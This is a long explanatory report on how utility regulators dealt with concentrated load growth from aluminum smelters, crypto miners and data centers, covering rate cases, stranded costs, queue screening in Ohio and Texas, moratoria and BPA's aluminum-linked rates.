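# How Energy Regulators Handled Rapid Load Growth from a Single New Industry

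## What utility regulators do and why a single new industry strains them

An electric utility delivers power to homes and businesses in a fixed territory, and in most of the United States no competitor may build a second set of power lines there. A public regulator therefore decides what the utility can charge and whom it must serve. Regulators rely on forecasts of how much power people will want in ten or twenty years. These forecasts are usually fairly accurate because a region's demand depends on many unrelated decisions, such as closing one factory, opening another, or buying an air conditioner.

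Three times since the 1930s, a single industry has asked North American utilities for far more power than they had planned to supply. Aluminum smelters did so from 1939, cryptocurrency miners from about 2014, and data centers in the 2020s. Regulators responded with waiting lists, moratoria, rates tied to the price of aluminum, minimum payments for miners and data centers, and, recently, federal orders. This report examines which of these tools protected other customers and the grid, and which institutional rules let regulators decide on the merits when governors, members of Congress and very large companies all had views on the outcome. The second question also matters for AI, because new oversight bodies will face firms of the same size, and in some cases the same firms.

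### Who regulates what

States have jurisdiction over most retail sales of electricity, meaning sales to the final user, though federal and municipal bodies also play a part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). In each state, a commission, usually of three to seven people, sets the rates and terms of investor-owned utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission across state lines and wholesale sales, from one power company to another. Grid operators run the high-voltage system and the wholesale market hour by hour. PJM covers Virginia and several other eastern and midwestern states. ERCOT covers most of Texas and is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

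A very large customer crosses these boundaries. A data center in Virginia buys its power on terms that the state commission approves, but the plants and lines that supply it may be in other states. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit body, describes one resulting gap. PJM requires each utility to secure enough generating capacity plus a reserve, but nobody plans generation for the whole region, so sound planning by one utility does not guarantee that the plants get built. The extent of FERC's authority over such customers is contested, and its orders on data centers since 2024 depend partly on that question.

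Two other kinds of body set their own rates, so the people who need the revenue also judge whether the rate is fair. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) is a federal agency that sells the output of 31 dams and one nuclear plant in the Pacific Northwest. It sets its prices in its own hearings, with limited review by FERC. The law requires BPA to supply any public utility that asks. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, notes that BPA had no such duty to factories but sold to them anyway. The smelters and other plants that bought this way were called direct-service industries. Many of BPA's utility customers are public utility districts, local bodies whose elected commissioners set the rates.

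### How a rate comes about

State commissions set rates in a proceeding called a rate case, which looks a good deal like a trial. The utility files its evidence, opponents file theirs, witnesses face cross-examination, and a party that loses can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. The first number to settle is the revenue requirement, the total the utility may collect in a year. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a primer from the national association of state commissioners, gives the formula:

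RR = (r × RB) + O&M + D + T

RB is the rate base, which is what the utility originally paid for the plants and lines now in service, less depreciation to date. The commission allows a rate of return r on that sum, to pay lenders and shareholders. O&M is operation and maintenance, D is the year's depreciation, and T is taxes. The commission then divides the total among classes of customers, a step called cost allocation, so reducing one class's share increases what others must pay. In NARUC's example, if households pay 30 percent and commercial customers pay 40, industry has to pay the remaining 30. The result is the tariff, the published rates and terms on which the utility must serve everyone in a class.

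By law, rates must be "just and reasonable", a deliberately loose standard. Since the Supreme Court decided the Hope Natural Gas case in 1944, courts have looked mainly at whether the end result is fair to investors and customers, and have left the method to the regulator. This gives a commission so much discretion that it can often reach the decision the governor wants without breaking the law.

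Utilities also may not discriminate unduly between customers. A smelter can pay less per kilowatt-hour than a bakery if it costs less to serve, but a utility cannot charge two smelters with identical costs different rates out of favoritism. Utilities also have a duty to serve any customer in their territory who accepts the tariff. This rule works for a bakery, but how it applies to a customer that uses as much power as a city is less settled. JLARC found that Virginia's utilities appear able to delay service to a large customer while transmission is short, but that it is unclear whether they may do so when generation is short.

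### A thirty-year asset and a five-year customer

A simple example shows the trouble with a sudden large customer. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a line, a substation and some generating capacity for one new factory. It depreciates the investment evenly over 30 years, at $10 million a year, and the commission allows a return of 8 percent. Ignoring taxes and running costs, the investment adds $34 million to the revenue requirement in the first year ($24 million of return and $10 million of depreciation), which the factory pays.

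The factory closes after five years, having paid $162 million. Of that, $112 million was return on the capital, much as early mortgage payments are mostly interest, so the utility still has $250 million on its books. In year six, the investment adds another $30 million to the revenue requirement. If 200,000 households are the only customers left to pay, each owes $150 that year for equipment built to serve the factory. A cost left to other customers in this way is called a stranded cost, and here it totals $510 million over the remaining 25 years.

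If a factory leaves before the utility has recovered what it spent to serve it, someone has to absorb the remaining cost. The commission could leave the loss with shareholders by refusing to let the utility collect the money, since recoverable costs, as NARUC describes them, generally cover plant that is "used and useful" and spending that was prudent. Shareholders will object, with some justification, that the duty to serve gave the utility little choice about building. The factory could instead have signed a contract at the start that required it to pay on leaving, which is the idea behind most of the newer tariffs. Growing demand from other customers may also use the spare capacity, which is plausible for a power plant near a city but much less so for a line to a remote site.

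Turning the factory away also has a downside, because a factory that stays for 30 years pays for everything built on its behalf and perhaps some of the utility's older fixed costs. The Congressional Research Service notes that higher sales might lead a utility to cut rates for everyone if it can accommodate the extra demand. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely the factory is to leave, which the regulator has to guess before construction begins.

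Future electricity demand is harder to predict when it comes from a single industry than from many unrelated factories, which usually close at different times and for different reasons. Aluminum smelters all sell into the same world market, and Bitcoin miners all depend on the price of Bitcoin, so a fall in either price gives the businesses that depend on it a reason to shut down at the same time.

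### Smelters, miners and data centers

Aluminum smelting requires a heavy electric current around the clock, and power is commonly around a third of the cost. BPA signed its first contract with the aluminum company ALCOA in December 1939, for 32.5 average megawatts (an average megawatt is one megawatt drawn all year). According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's ten smelters used 3,150 average megawatts at full operation and employed around 11,000 people. BPA reports a lower peak of 2,500 for all its direct-service industries in 1995, possibly because it counts actual sales rather than use at full operation. These industries paid BPA $448 million in 1992, a quarter of its revenue. They were also useful to BPA because their demand was steady and they had agreed to let it cut a quarter of their supply in an emergency.

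Although a smelter cannot move, it can shut down. By the summer of 2001, all ten smelters had closed or were running at a very limited level, after facing higher power prices, cheaper foreign competition and a West Coast energy crisis. BPA's industrial load fell from about 3,000 average megawatts in 1995 to about 300 in 2006. Some companies had closed their plants during the crisis and resold their cheap federal power at a large profit, which the Council says angered citizens and lawmakers.

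Cryptocurrency miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a public ledger and collects new coins. Electricity made up more than 80 percent of cash operating costs for the mining firms surveyed in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, so miners go wherever power is cheap. They can move quickly because the machines stack in shipping containers. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the American share of world Bitcoin mining rose from 3.4 percent in January 2020 to 37.8 percent in January 2022, after China cracked down on the business. Two of the largest American mines stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and their operators expect each to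 need up to 500 megawatts.

Nobody knows precisely how much power American cryptocurrency miners use. EIA put it at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 0.6 to 2.3 percent of national consumption, and the Department of Energy's range for 2024 is about 25 to 100. EIA began a mandatory survey in January 2024 to get better numbers, but withdrew it on March 1 in negotiations with mining companies that had sued. The 2024 range is probably already out of date. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* cites preliminary Cambridge research showing that worldwide use rose 38 percent in the 18 months to December 2025. Demand also rises with Bitcoin's price. In a Department of Energy model described by the Congressional Research Service, each $1,000 increase in the monthly price was associated with another 0.58 terawatt-hours of American consumption.

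Data centers use more electricity than either. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), produced for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that they used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total, excluding cryptocurrency. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, with an outer range of 521 to 843. These figures are also modeled, based on server shipments and assumptions about how heavily the servers are used. On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of about 1,400 sites, which it plans to run in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). National shares also obscure how uneven the growth is across states. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, according to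 Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026).

In common units the three compare like this:

| | Load | Power as a share of costs | Ties to the site | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest smelters | 3,150 average MW at full operation | Around a third of production cost | Plant cannot move but can shut | 3.5 per average MW |
| US cryptocurrency miners | 2,850 to 11,400 average MW in 2024 | Over 80% of cash operating costs | Few; machines travel in containers | No reliable national count |
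| US data centers | About 21,900 average MW in 2024 | About 7% of annual cost, servers included | Building stays; servers last about 5 years | Roughly 0.25 to 1.5 per MW of capacity |

Power's 7 percent share of costs comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI of a typical AI data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Each megawatt of equipment costs $8.5 million a year in total, including about $0.6 million for power at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. That total includes the servers, whereas the miners' 80 percent excludes their machines. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, objects that chips are so expensive that including them makes power look trivial, but the total is more useful to a regulator. If the price of power doubled, the modeled data center's costs would rise by about 7 percent, which its owner might pay, but the same doubling would drive out a miner. A higher rate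 can therefore ration miners' use of power but will barely slow data centers. For the same reason, data centers can afford to pay for what utilities build for them.

Data centers fall somewhere in between on permanence. JLARC found that companies weigh the cost of a site over 15 to 20 years, which is longer than a miner's planning horizon but well short of the 30 years in the example above. According to JLARC, the cost could be stranded if the forecast demand never appears or if several large data centers close.

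Jobs matter because politicians usually hope to get them in exchange for electricity. A typical data center building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 at the height of construction. *Artificial Jobs*, from Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group critical of the industry, estimates that data centers provided as few as 23,000 permanent jobs nationwide in 2024, or about 1.5 per megawatt on its capacity figures. Latitude Media cites 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts at the most automated sites. Both figures are based on capacity, while the smelters' figures are based on power drawn. Data centers draw perhaps half of what their grid connections allow, so their jobs per megawatt could double on the smelters' measure but would still be lower than the smelters'.

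### Independent judgment

Demands on this scale put regulators under pressure from companies that want power soon, governors who want the investment, and many residents who want neither the buildings nor the bills. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers in the November 2026 elections.

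A regulator exercises independent judgment when it bases a decision on evidence and law, and would have made the same decision even if the officials or firms with power over it had wanted a different one. Politics can still affect its decisions through legislation, since the regulator should follow the new statute if a legislature changes the law. Independence also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an independent commission can misread a forecast as badly as anyone else.

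Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator is independent, because they see only the decision it made, not the one it would have made under different political pressures. A regulator that agrees with the politicians who oversee it may be independent or obedient. Suppose an independent commission would agree with the governor in seven cases out of ten, because both read the same forecasts, while an obedient one would agree every time. The obedient commission is then only about 1.4 times as likely as the independent one to agree in a single case, but about 35 times as likely to agree in ten cases in a row. However, a single industry rarely gives a commission ten comparable cases, and the public may never learn what the governor really wanted.

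J.D. Ross, the first administrator of the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), wanted to keep aluminum smelters out of the Northwest until the Grand Coulee Dam was finished, because they used a lot of power and employed few people. In 1938 and early 1939, Congress questioned the agency sharply about its low revenues. Ross died in March 1939, President Roosevelt appointed Paul Raver in September, and in December Raver signed BPA's first aluminum contract, with ALCOA. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council says the agency had to raise its sales to satisfy Congress. That may be right, but Raver also had a finished dam with too few customers and a new transmission line to Vancouver, Washington, where the smelter would stand, so he might have signed the contract even without pressure from Congress.

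The same puzzle arose when the aluminum industry was in decline. ALCOA had idled its smelter at Wenatchee, Washington, and would have owed the Chelan County Public Utility District $67 million if the plant had not restarted by June 2017. That May, the district's elected commissioners agreed to change the contract in return for $7.3 million, so that the company could keep considering a restart. The payment is consistent with either a sensible price for keeping a large employer's option open or deference to that employer.

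A ruling against the governor is better evidence of a commission's independence than a ruling in his favor, though the commission may simply be obeying someone else, such as the utility. Independence is also harder to judge when the governor appoints commissioners who already share his views. He gets the rulings he wants without pressuring them, yet their decisions would count as independent because they would have ruled the same way whatever he wanted. The more informative cases are those in which the pressure changed but the facts did not, or in which an official said no and then either kept or lost the job.

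## Testing and pausing requests for power

An application for power commits the applicant to very little. A developer who hasn't settled on a site can apply to several utilities and build wherever it first gets a good answer, and each utility may see only its own application. A utility that plans for every megawatt requested may build lines and plants that nobody uses, leaving other customers with a bill like the one worked out above for the factory that closed after five years. If it discounts the requests too heavily, it will run short when serious customers arrive. Most utilities try to work out which requests are real, increasingly by making applicants spend money. Some have temporarily stopped taking applications.

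### Estimating how much load will arrive

The best evidence that a project is real is something the applicant would lose by cancelling. A signed service agreement is the strongest evidence if the applicant must still pay for construction after cancelling. Site control, meaning ownership of the land or an exclusive right to it, is weaker evidence because land can be resold. A larger deposit is better evidence than a smaller one. AEP Texas, a utility in the American Electric Power (AEP) group, asks for proof of financial capability, construction money up front, a study fee and site control, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The utility also asks applicants to disclose any overlapping requests.

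A planner can turn this evidence into a forecast by giving each request a probability p of arriving:

Expected load = (MW₁ × p₁) + (MW₂ × p₂) + … + (MWₙ × pₙ)

Suppose a utility has three requests, with probabilities chosen for illustration:

| Request | Evidence | Size (MW) | Probability | Expected load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signed agreement, land owned, large deposit | 300 | 0.9 | 270 |
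| B | Option on land, study paid for | 500 | 0.4 | 200 |
| C | No site, same project proposed in other states | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,800 | | 570 |

The utility has 1,800 MW of requests and an expected load of 570 MW, but no combination of these projects adds up to 570. If the three developers decide independently, the most likely outcome, at 49 percent, is that only A arrives and the load is 300 MW. There is also a 42 percent chance that 800 MW or more arrives. But decisions within one industry are not really independent, so very low and very high totals are both more likely than in this simple calculation, even though the average stays at 570. For example, if lenders lose interest in data centers, all three developers may cancel in the same year.

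Large customers usually add load over several years, on what planners call a ramp schedule. If all three projects ramped up evenly over four years, the expected load in the first year would be about 143 MW. Data centers also draw perhaps half of what their connections allow, so a planner who treats the contracted figure as the eventual load could overestimate it by a factor of two, even if every probability is correct.

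Duplicate requests are harder to handle because no single utility can detect them. If a developer is certain to build one 1,000 MW campus and has applied in three states, each equally likely to be chosen, each utility should count a third of the load. If all three plan for the whole campus, they will prepare 3,000 MW of capacity for 1,000 MW of load. The obvious remedy is disclosure. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, set disclosure duties for loads of 75 MW or more.

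Planners ought to base the probabilities on experience. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, considered applying a "realization rate" in 2026, based on how many of the computing loads that were due to connect had done so. According to Data Center Frontier, it instead recommended counting the projects that qualified for its new study process. That method is cruder in one sense, since it either counts a project or excludes it, but developers can't argue with a planner about whether a project's chances are 40 or 60 percent.

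### The Northwest's five nuclear plants

In the 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest expected demand to keep growing about as fast as it had in previous decades and to exceed what the dams could supply. BPA and many of its customer utilities took part in building five nuclear plants to make up the difference. Only one went into service. In 1983, the public consortium behind the plants defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to finance two of the unfinished plants.

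A small error in the assumed growth rate becomes a large error in forecast demand over the time it takes to build a nuclear plant. If planners assume growth of 5 percent a year and the true figure is 2 percent, their forecast will be about 54 percent too high after 15 years, when most of the money for the plant has already been spent.

BPA raised its rates by nearly 250 percent between 1979 and 1983. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council calls this a devastating blow to the aluminum companies, which had paid very competitive rates until then. Higher rates also give every customer a reason to use less power, so an overbuilt system can lose some of the sales that were supposed to pay for it.

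The forecast explains only part of the increase. The Council also points to the rising cost of the plants, which would have been a problem even if demand had grown as forecast. The planners' error also differs from the one utilities risk today, because they extended a trend in total demand, while a utility with a queue of data centers adds up applications. But utilities today still face the cost of committing to a thirty-year plant before the customers have committed to anything.

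### What happened in Ohio when applicants had to pay

AEP Ohio, the investor-owned utility that serves Columbus, had requests from data centers for more than 30 GW of power. The highest combined demand from all its customers in recent years was about 10.5 GW, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. In July 2025 the state commission approved a new tariff for data centers, with long contracts and minimum payments, and a procedure for reducing the number of pending requests.

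The law firm Vorys sets out the steps applicants had to follow in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. Applicants had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of roughly $10,000 to $100,000. They had to name a specific site and show that they owned it or had exclusive rights to it. Once AEP Ohio had finished the study and drawn up a service plan, the applicant had 60 days to sign. Signing made the applicant liable for all construction costs if it cancelled the project or delayed it by more than a year. Applicants who missed a deadline went to the back of the line.

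Requests for studies totaled 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites, about 43 percent of the original load. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, citing the utility's letter to the commission, reports that signed agreements covered 5,642 MW by February 12, 2026. That is about 43 percent of the load in the study requests and less than a fifth of the original load, but still more than half of AEP Ohio's recent peak demand.

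The first cut is striking because the fee was so small, less than $300 per megawatt for a site of average size. A megawatt of AI computing equipment costs around $8.5 million a year to own and run, so a developer with serious plans would hardly notice the fee. But applicants deciding whether to pay already knew the contract terms that would come later, and some may have left because of those terms.

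AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026), and many of the withdrawn projects probably were speculative. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that the tariff penalizes large customers that Ohio should welcome. A withdrawal doesn't show whether the developer was speculating or had a real project and found the terms too expensive, so the fall from 30 GW is an upper limit on how much of the queue was speculative. A better estimate would require finding out how many of the withdrawn projects were later built in other states.

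AEP used the wrong probability in its load forecasts. In an earlier submission to PJM, it started from about 35 GW of requests in Ohio, kept only applicants with land who were ready to sign, and multiplied the remainder by 60 percent, the share of contracted capacity that customers had to pay for whether or not they used it. The new tariff raised that share to as much as 85 percent, and in September 2025 AEP (2025) multiplied the 13.0 GW of study requests by 85 percent to get a forecast of 11.1 GW. The minimum payment determines how much revenue is safe once a customer has signed, but it does not measure how likely the customer is to sign. Switching from 60 to 85 percent raises the forecast for the same projects by about 42 percent. Stricter terms do make the remaining applicants more credible, but nobody has shown that they do so by that amount.

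AEP had a reason to count unsigned load, since applicants in Ohio could not sign until their studies were complete, and a forecast limited to signed customers would have left out lines those applicants needed. But utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little to lose from an optimistic forecast. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay part of the cost of securing power plants for forecast demand, said the 13 GW figure was at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The signed total was 7.4 GW below the 13 GW figure. Later applicants may fill some of the gap, since AEP expected these loads to ramp up between 2031 and 2035, but on the evidence so far the manufacturers' criticism was too cautious.

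### The Texas queue

Texas has the same problem on a much larger scale. In December 2025, ERCOT had more than 233 GW of requests from large customers, almost 300 percent more than a year earlier, Utility Dive reported. It received another 198 requests in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), a presentation to ERCOT's board. By August 3 the total was about 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has recorded. About 90 percent of that total was for data centers.

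ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026, which Data Center Frontier summarizes, sorts an earlier total of 445.8 GW by how far each project had got:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

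Few of these requests were drawing power, partly because most were only months old and a large data center takes years to build. The 72 percent with no studies are stronger evidence of speculation. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said in November that speculation by developers had inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His remark is more credible than the same claim from an opponent of data centers, because Vistra sells electricity and gains when investors expect demand to rise sharply.

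ERCOT used to study large projects one at a time. In June 2026 it adopted Batch Zero, a process for studying competing projects of 75 MW or more together to determine how much load each part of the grid can support. Projects that had completed earlier studies can enter as "base load" and keep the capacity those studies gave them (ERCOT, *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*, 2026). Others enter as "studied load" and receive whatever capacity the new study finds available. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) estimated that developers submitted about 205 GW, which is less than half the queue but more than twice ERCOT's record peak. On September 3 ERCOT told utilities which projects it had provisionally classed as base load or studied load and which it had excluded, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Anyone who disagreed had three business days to dispute the result.

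AEP Texas alone reported 41 GW of contracted load additions through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6. Contracts are much better evidence of future demand than requests, but Texas probably won't build enough plants and lines to serve all of them on time, and AEP warns that the dates depend on available resources.

### Getting companies to answer

All of these estimates depend on what applicants disclose. For Batch Zero, ERCOT requires sworn answers from a representative with authority to bind the company, and a sworn statement from the utility involved. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* lists the forms, including a separate one for applicants relying on an affiliate to meet the criteria. ERCOT can insist on all this because a developer who refuses to answer can lose its place.

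EIA had no such leverage when it tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024, because the miners already had their power. It had to rely on its legal authority to compel answers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must normally invite public comment and then get approval from the White House budget office before sending the same questions to ten or more firms. An agency can skip the comment period if waiting would probably cause public harm, and EIA obtained emergency approval that January on the ground that mining might strain the grid that winter.

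Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and on March 1 EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received and start again with a comment period. The case ended before any court decided whether EIA could ask miners these questions through the ordinary procedure, and the settlement did not prevent it from trying.

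The miners therefore won on procedure, but their victory had a practical effect because a fast-growing industry can change a lot while an agency waits for comments. EIA has been more careful with its data-center survey and published it first as a proposal, so the survey's national data will arrive well after Ohio and Texas have had to make their decisions.

### Who declares a moratorium, and what ends it

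A utility that cannot sort its requests quickly enough may stop accepting them. The table compares six cases in which a utility or a state did so:

| Pause | Who declared it | Stated reason | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelan County, Washington, 2014 | Elected utility commissioners | Surge of requests from miners and data processors | December 2014 to at least March 2016 | New rate |
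| Chelan County, 2018 | Elected utility commissioners | Costs and risks of serving miners | March 2018 to April 2019 | New rate |
| Douglas County, Washington, 2019 | Public utility district | Fast growth in use by miners and data centers | From May 2019 | New rates |
| AEP Ohio, 2023 | The utility | Study of 30 GW of expected load | March 2023 to July 2025 | Commission order and new tariff |
| New York, 2026 | State government | Time to write development rules | Up to a year from July 2026 | New rules |
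| Texas, 2026 | Governor | Possible danger to the grid | From August 3, 2026 | Audit of projects |

Chelan's public utility district, which runs large dams on the Columbia River, left the fullest record of its reasoning. In December 2014 its commissioners stopped accepting applications for new loads of one average megawatt or more at a single location. By May 2015 miners and data processors were using almost 2 MW, only about 1 percent of the district's average load, according to a trade-press report the district posted. Staff worried about the pace of growth and about customers who might soon leave. They also noted that Chelan could otherwise sell the same power at a profit. Some applicants got around the limit by asking for just under 1 MW.

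The commissioners reviewed the pause at public meetings in June, July and December 2015. By December, staff had concluded that a large customer caused the same problems only if it also used a great deal of power in a small space. According to a second report posted by Chelan PUD, the commissioners narrowed the pause to server operations using at least 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, let everyone else apply again, and set another hearing for March 2016. The pause was not short, but the commissioners had to defend it in public because of the scheduled reviews, and they dropped the part they could no longer justify.

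A second pause began on March 19, 2018. That December, after a dozen meetings, the commissioners adopted a new rate for cryptocurrency operations and lifted the pause in two stages, according to a district statement published in Lake Chelan Now. Staff first resumed work on applications received before March 19. They began accepting new ones on April 1, 2019, when the new rate took effect, so nobody could rush in at the old rate.

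Neighboring Douglas County had managed with a pause of about two months in 2014. Later that year it lowered the size at which a customer needed a special contract from 2.5 MW to 1.5 MW. Its next pause went less smoothly. According to *Washington County to Vote on Cryptomining Utility Rate Hike* (Kneedler, 2020), the utility district published a proposal for steep rate increases on December 6, 2019, three days before the public hearing. After complaints from companies and the regional port authority, the district dropped the immediate increases and moved the start to July 2020. It had apparently spent little of the seven-month pause consulting its customers about the rates.

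AEP Ohio's pause let a monopoly turn away an entire class of customers for 28 months on the basis of its own forecast. The utility said its transmission planners needed the time to study the expected load. According to the Buckeye Institute, it acted without prior approval from the state commission. Unlike Chelan, AEP Ohio had no hearing schedule that required it to narrow the pause or defend it at intervals. The commission did spend 14 months on the contested tariff case, and its order of July 9, 2025 required AEP Ohio to lift the pause once the tariff took effect.

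Texas Governor Greg Abbott wrote to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas on August 3, 2026, and told them to audit data-center projects before approving any more. Utility Dive's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026) reports that his questions went beyond the grid to where data centers would get their water and whether they received tax breaks or other public money. ERCOT halted its classification notices the same day. It expected to file its audit report on December 10, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026), but it had already said it would miss its April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study.

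*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already been planning audits, and that Governor Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements. The state commission had approved the Batch Zero rules on June 18, when the queue stood at about 438 GW. The queue was 8 percent larger when the governor intervened six weeks later. Political pressure had changed much more than the grid had, so the case can reveal something about the regulator's independence. ERCOT also said it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The delay may simply reflect the time needed to question more than 400 data centers, but it also spared candidates from defending new approvals.

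### The duty to serve and the case for rationing

A pause conflicts with the utility's duty to serve, which exists because customers cannot buy power from anyone else. If a monopoly could choose its customers, it could favor friends or shut out an existing customer's competitor, and a company could not safely invest based on a published rate. Malachi Salcido, who ran a server business in Chelan County, told the commissioners in 2015 that he had based his plans on the existing rate and that the proposed rate was three times as high.

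The argument for rationing starts with physical limits. If a line can carry another 100 MW and applicants want 1,000, the utility has to refuse some of them whatever the law says, and serving them in order of application favors whoever filed a speculative request first. Fairness is another reason to ration cheap hydropower. Chelan's dams produce a fixed amount of low-cost energy, so each megawatt that goes to a miner is one the district cannot sell elsewhere for the benefit of the residents who own the district.

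Utilities can use price to settle much of the question of which requests to accept. Chelan's staff designed their proposed rate so that new server operations would leave other customers no better or worse off. If a utility gets such a rate right, it has little reason to refuse a customer who will pay it, unless the equipment to deliver the power does not yet exist. Setting the rate and building the equipment would justify a temporary pause, but not an indefinite one. Pricing works better for miners than for data centers, because data centers can pay almost any plausible rate and would still fill the available lines.

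In 2019 Québec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, set a quota for new blockchain users. It reserved a block of 300 MW for them, and they had to accept supply cuts when demand was high. A fixed block limits the damage if the industry collapses and still lets some applicants in. But the regulator has to decide how large the block should be, and someone has to choose which applicants get power.

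Officials usually want to choose among requests for power based on jobs, and the Northwest's history shows why that is risky. Ross wanted the smelters to wait for Grand Coulee Dam, which was sensible given the figures he had in 1938. But during the Second World War, Grand Coulee alone supplied the power to make the aluminum in about a third of American warplanes, according to one estimate cited by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

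## Electricity rates tied to the price of aluminum

By the mid-1980s, BPA was more worried about losing its smelters than about supplying them. It had raised its rates steeply to pay for the nuclear plants, and it had more power than it could sell. According to the *Report of the Committee on Power Marketing Agencies* (1987), a review by energy lawyers, the direct-service industries, mostly smelters, took about a quarter of BPA's load, and their purchases had become erratic. In 1986 BPA began to let the smelters' electricity rate rise and fall with the price of aluminum. Ohio's state commission approved a similar arrangement for a single smelter in 2009, with much weaker protection for other customers. By the time that smelter closed, the discounts had cost the local utility and its other customers $218 million.

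### When a discount pays for itself

A smelter cannot raise its prices when its power gets more expensive. Aluminum trades on the London Metal Exchange, and about 150 smelters worldwide compete to sell it, as Pete Forsyth of Kaiser Aluminum told the Industry Study Group (2000), a forum on the Northwest smelters' future. Since power is about a third of production cost, a fall in the metal price can leave a smelter losing money on every pound. Many Northwest plants had become "swing" plants, which cut production when prices were low and restored it when they recovered.

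BPA's costs hardly fall when a smelter shuts, because it still has to pay for its dams and nuclear debt. It can sell the unused power to someone else, but perhaps for much less. In March 1986, with oil and gas prices falling, BPA proposed selling spare energy for 7 to 22.2 mills per kilowatt-hour ($7 to $22.20 per megawatt-hour). The standard rate for smelters was 22.8 mills.

A discount can therefore help other customers, but only if the smelter would otherwise have closed. Let s be the standard rate, d the discounted rate and m the market price of the power if the smelter doesn't use it. If the smelter would have closed, the discount brings in an extra d − m per kilowatt-hour. If it would have stayed open anyway, the discount loses s − d. The discount is worth offering when the probability of closure, q, satisfies:

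q > (s − d) / (s − m)

With a standard rate of 22.8 mills, a discounted rate of 16.8 and a market price of 10, chosen for illustration, the discount raises BPA's expected revenue only if the probability of closure without it is above 47 percent. The smelter's managers know this probability better than the regulator does, and they have an incentive to exaggerate it. If the market price is higher than the standard rate, no discount can be justified this way, because BPA would earn more by letting the smelter close.

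BPA applied a version of this test, which it described in a Federal Register notice (1986). It projected what the smelters would pay at the standard rate, then added what it could earn by selling the power they stopped using and by offering occasional short-term discounts. A variable rate had to bring in more than that total. BPA had already tried short-term discounts alone, but they only partly steadied demand, since no company would plan a plant's future around a discount that might end in a few months.

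### BPA's formula

The variable rate had a flat middle section, called the plateau, where smelters paid the standard rate. Below the plateau they paid less, and above it they paid more. In the first year, with the aluminum price P in cents per pound, the rate in mills per kilowatt-hour was:

| Aluminum price (cents per pound) | Rate (mills per kWh) |
|---|---|
| Below 53.2 | 15.0 |
| 53.2 to 61 | 22.8 − 1.0 × (61 − P) |
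| 61 to 72 | 22.8 |
| 72 to about 79.7 | 22.8 + 0.75 × (P − 72) |
| Above about 79.7 | 28.6 |

When aluminum sells for 55 cents a pound, the price is 6 cents below the plateau of 61 to 72 cents, so the smelter pays 22.8 − 6 = 16.8 mills per kilowatt-hour. At 78 cents, the price is 6 cents above the plateau, so the smelter pays 22.8 + 0.75 × 6 = 27.3 mills. BPA calculated the rate using the aluminum price from three months earlier.

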